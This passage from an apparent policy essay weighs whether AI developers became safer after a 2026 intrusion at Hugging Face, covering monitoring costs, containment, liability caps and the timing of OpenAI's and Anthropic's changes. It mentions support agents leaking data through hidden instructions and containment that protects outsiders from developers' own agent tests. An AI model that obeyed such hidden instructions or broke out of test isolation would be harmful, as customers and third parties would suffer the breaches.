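Concern about reputation seems to have affected disclosure more clearly than it affected engineering. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that AI executives publicly demanded more detail in late July, and that OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after its review. OpenAI may have planned a report anyway, but the demand gave it a reason to commit to one publicly.

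The continuing cost of monitoring is better evidence that OpenAI changed its behaviour than the cost of the investigation. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If that computing costs more than $35 million a year, monitoring costs more each year than the estimated $7 million spent on the investigation. OpenAI also wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

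### Safer agents or shifted risk

The best argument that developers have become safer is that they gave up time on their most valuable work before any court ordered them to. A company that wanted only to shift the cost to others could have rewritten its contracts and kept training. OpenAI's new rule on alerts also addresses the decision that its staff seem to have got wrong in June.

The best argument that developers are shifting risk is that much of their new containment protects outsiders from the developers' own tests, while they still cap their liability to customers at about a year's fees. OpenAI's terms now also state that customers are responsible for their agents' actions. Uren reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that leading developers were asking for liability shields, or for exemptions from competition law so that they could coordinate on safety. A liability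 shield would leave victims with more of the loss, while coordination might prevent some breaches.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different victims. A company in Hugging Face's position is probably safer than it was in July. A retailer has gained less protection against leaks by its own support agent, and would now find it harder to blame the developer for one.

The new terms may still prevent some breaches by giving retailers more reason to limit what their agents can read, but they don't encourage developers to make their models resist hidden instructions.

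#### What caused the changes

OpenAI said it made its August changes because of the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Either reason alone could have justified stricter isolation. OpenAI did not mention the risk of lawsuits, but a company that might be sued has good reason to avoid the subject in public.

OpenAI announced the August changes six days before Alabama's subpoena, so the subpoena did not prompt them. Anthropic's security drive began about three months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so it cannot have been a reaction to it. Anthropic's October disclosure also came before the federal task force's warning about unspecified consequences, which Eastland reported, so the warning did not prompt the disclosure.

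Some precautions in place before the July intrusion were there because of regulation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that matched parts of its safety work to requirements in California and the EU and described other parts as going beyond the law. Those precautions did not prevent the intrusion.

The EU's new product liability rules on destroyed data may provide better evidence of whether liability changes what vendors do, because they affect some customers but not others. If vendors add protection against deletion in Europe but leave their US products unchanged, liability will be the most likely reason.
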